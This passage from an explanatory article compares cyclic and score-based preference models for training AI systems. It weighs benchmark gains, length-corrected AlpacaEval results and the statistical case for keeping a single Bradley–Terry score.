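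The largest gain, 7.4 points, mostly disappears in the second row. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained both kinds of model on a version of the same data. The score-only model did almost five points better than in the original comparison, and the arrows' lead fell to 1.2 points. Choosing the best number of dimensions after seeing the test results also favours the arrows, since the score-only model had just one version.

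Representing cycles can do little to improve a model's results on these benchmarks. Two responses can't form a cycle, and a question with one correct response among four already has a winner. Most of the improvement probably comes from something else, such as the extra numbers the network can adjust.

In one trained combined model, the "cyclic" part was partly acting as a second score. If its arrows represented only cycles, they would average out to zero over all responses, but they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). When arrows lean in a common direction, their term includes an ordinary difference in scores. Design choices unrelated to cycles also changed accuracy by about as much as the reported gains. On the Llama model, removing the limit on the arrows' length lowered accuracy by 0.97 points in one version and raised it by 0.58 in another.

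Both papers test their models on cycles that the researchers constructed. They started with responses that already had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They labelled A as better than B on one quality, B as better than C on another, and C as better than A on a third. Zhang and colleagues' model got 100% of these comparisons right, while the score-only model got between 50% and 63%. No score can get more than two thirds of a three-way cycle right, so these results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that annotators' overall preferences contain such cycles.

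#### Results after training an AI model

Developers use preference models mainly to train other AI models. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with arrows to models trained with scores in 12 settings of AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge chose the responses of the models trained with arrows more often in all 12 settings, but those models also wrote longer responses, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens compared with 1,969. After the benchmark's correction for length, the models trained with arrows did worse than those trained with scores in 10 of the 12 settings.

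*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports better results with the same correction. After three rounds of training with preference models based on Gemma 2B, its full method won 44.8% of comparisons, compared with 40.1% for scores and 40.3% for arrows. With preference models based on Llama 8B, the full method won 41.9%, compared with 40.6% for scores and 41.1% for arrows.

The full method also changes the weight of each part from round to round. In round t, it multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has zero weight in the first round, yet the Gemma-based version won 40.3% of its comparisons after that round, compared with 37.4% for ordinary scores. At least the early part of the gain must come from a better or larger score signal rather than from cycles. By the third round, the cyclic part had only 42% of its normal weight. Starting with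 more weight on the cyclic part gave worse results than keeping the weights constant.

A more direct test would use human judgements of all three pairs in each of many triples. Researchers could train on two pairs from each triple and hide the third. If people's preferences contain regular cycles, the cyclic part should predict the hidden pairs better than a score model with the same number of parameters.

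### The case for keeping a score

A single score is wrong about any real cycle, but it may still predict preferences better than separate estimates for each pair because it combines evidence across pairs. If annotators compare every pair among ten responses, the fitted difference between two of them also uses their comparisons with the other eight. When preferences are close to evenly split and have no cyclic component, this makes the estimate as precise as a direct comparison with five times as many labels.

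A cyclic component adds an error to the single score's predictions that more labels can't remove. Whether the score or a model that estimates each pair separately predicts better therefore depends on the component's size. With 20 comparisons per pair, the score predicts a close pair better on average if the cyclic part of the pair's log-odds is below 0.4, which corresponds to an error of up to ten percentage points in the win rate. With 200 comparisons per pair, the limit falls to about 0.13, or three points. Most training datasets have far fewer than 20 labels per pair, so a model that estimates each pair separately could easily learn cycles that are only noise.

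Ge and colleagues describe the usual justification for this kind of fit: annotators are all trying to judge the same truth and sometimes make mistakes. This is plausible when annotators judge whether a piece of code works or a summary contains an error, and averaging is then the right way to treat disagreement. Ge and colleagues argue that the justification doesn't hold when people disagree because they have different values.

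Even then, a developer can't decide what to do from a cycle alone. In the symmetric Condorcet paradox, no response is best, and equal scores represent this correctly. Training on equal scores leaves the reference model unchanged. If that model writes the three responses equally often, it already matches the Nash equilibrium. The damage in the colour experiment came from tiny accidental differences in the scores and a penalty too weak to limit their effect. A developer can address both problems without giving up the single score.

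Following majorities exactly also makes the result sensitive to who is sampled. In the 55:45 example, a model trained to the equilibrium always writes A. But in a sample of 100 people, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than half prefer A to B, in which case the model always writes B. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first in nearly all such samples.

The argument for a score is weakest when a cycle is large, reliable and lopsided, as in the example with majorities of 90%, 60% and 60%. In that case, the score leads the AI model to write a response that most people would trade for a particular alternative, and collecting more labels makes the score more precise without fixing the problem. A developer who finds such a cycle could first check whether the instructions or the mix of annotators changed between pairs. If the cycle remains, the developer has to choose between the response with the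 best average and a mixture of responses that no single response beats, and the comparisons alone don't determine which is better.
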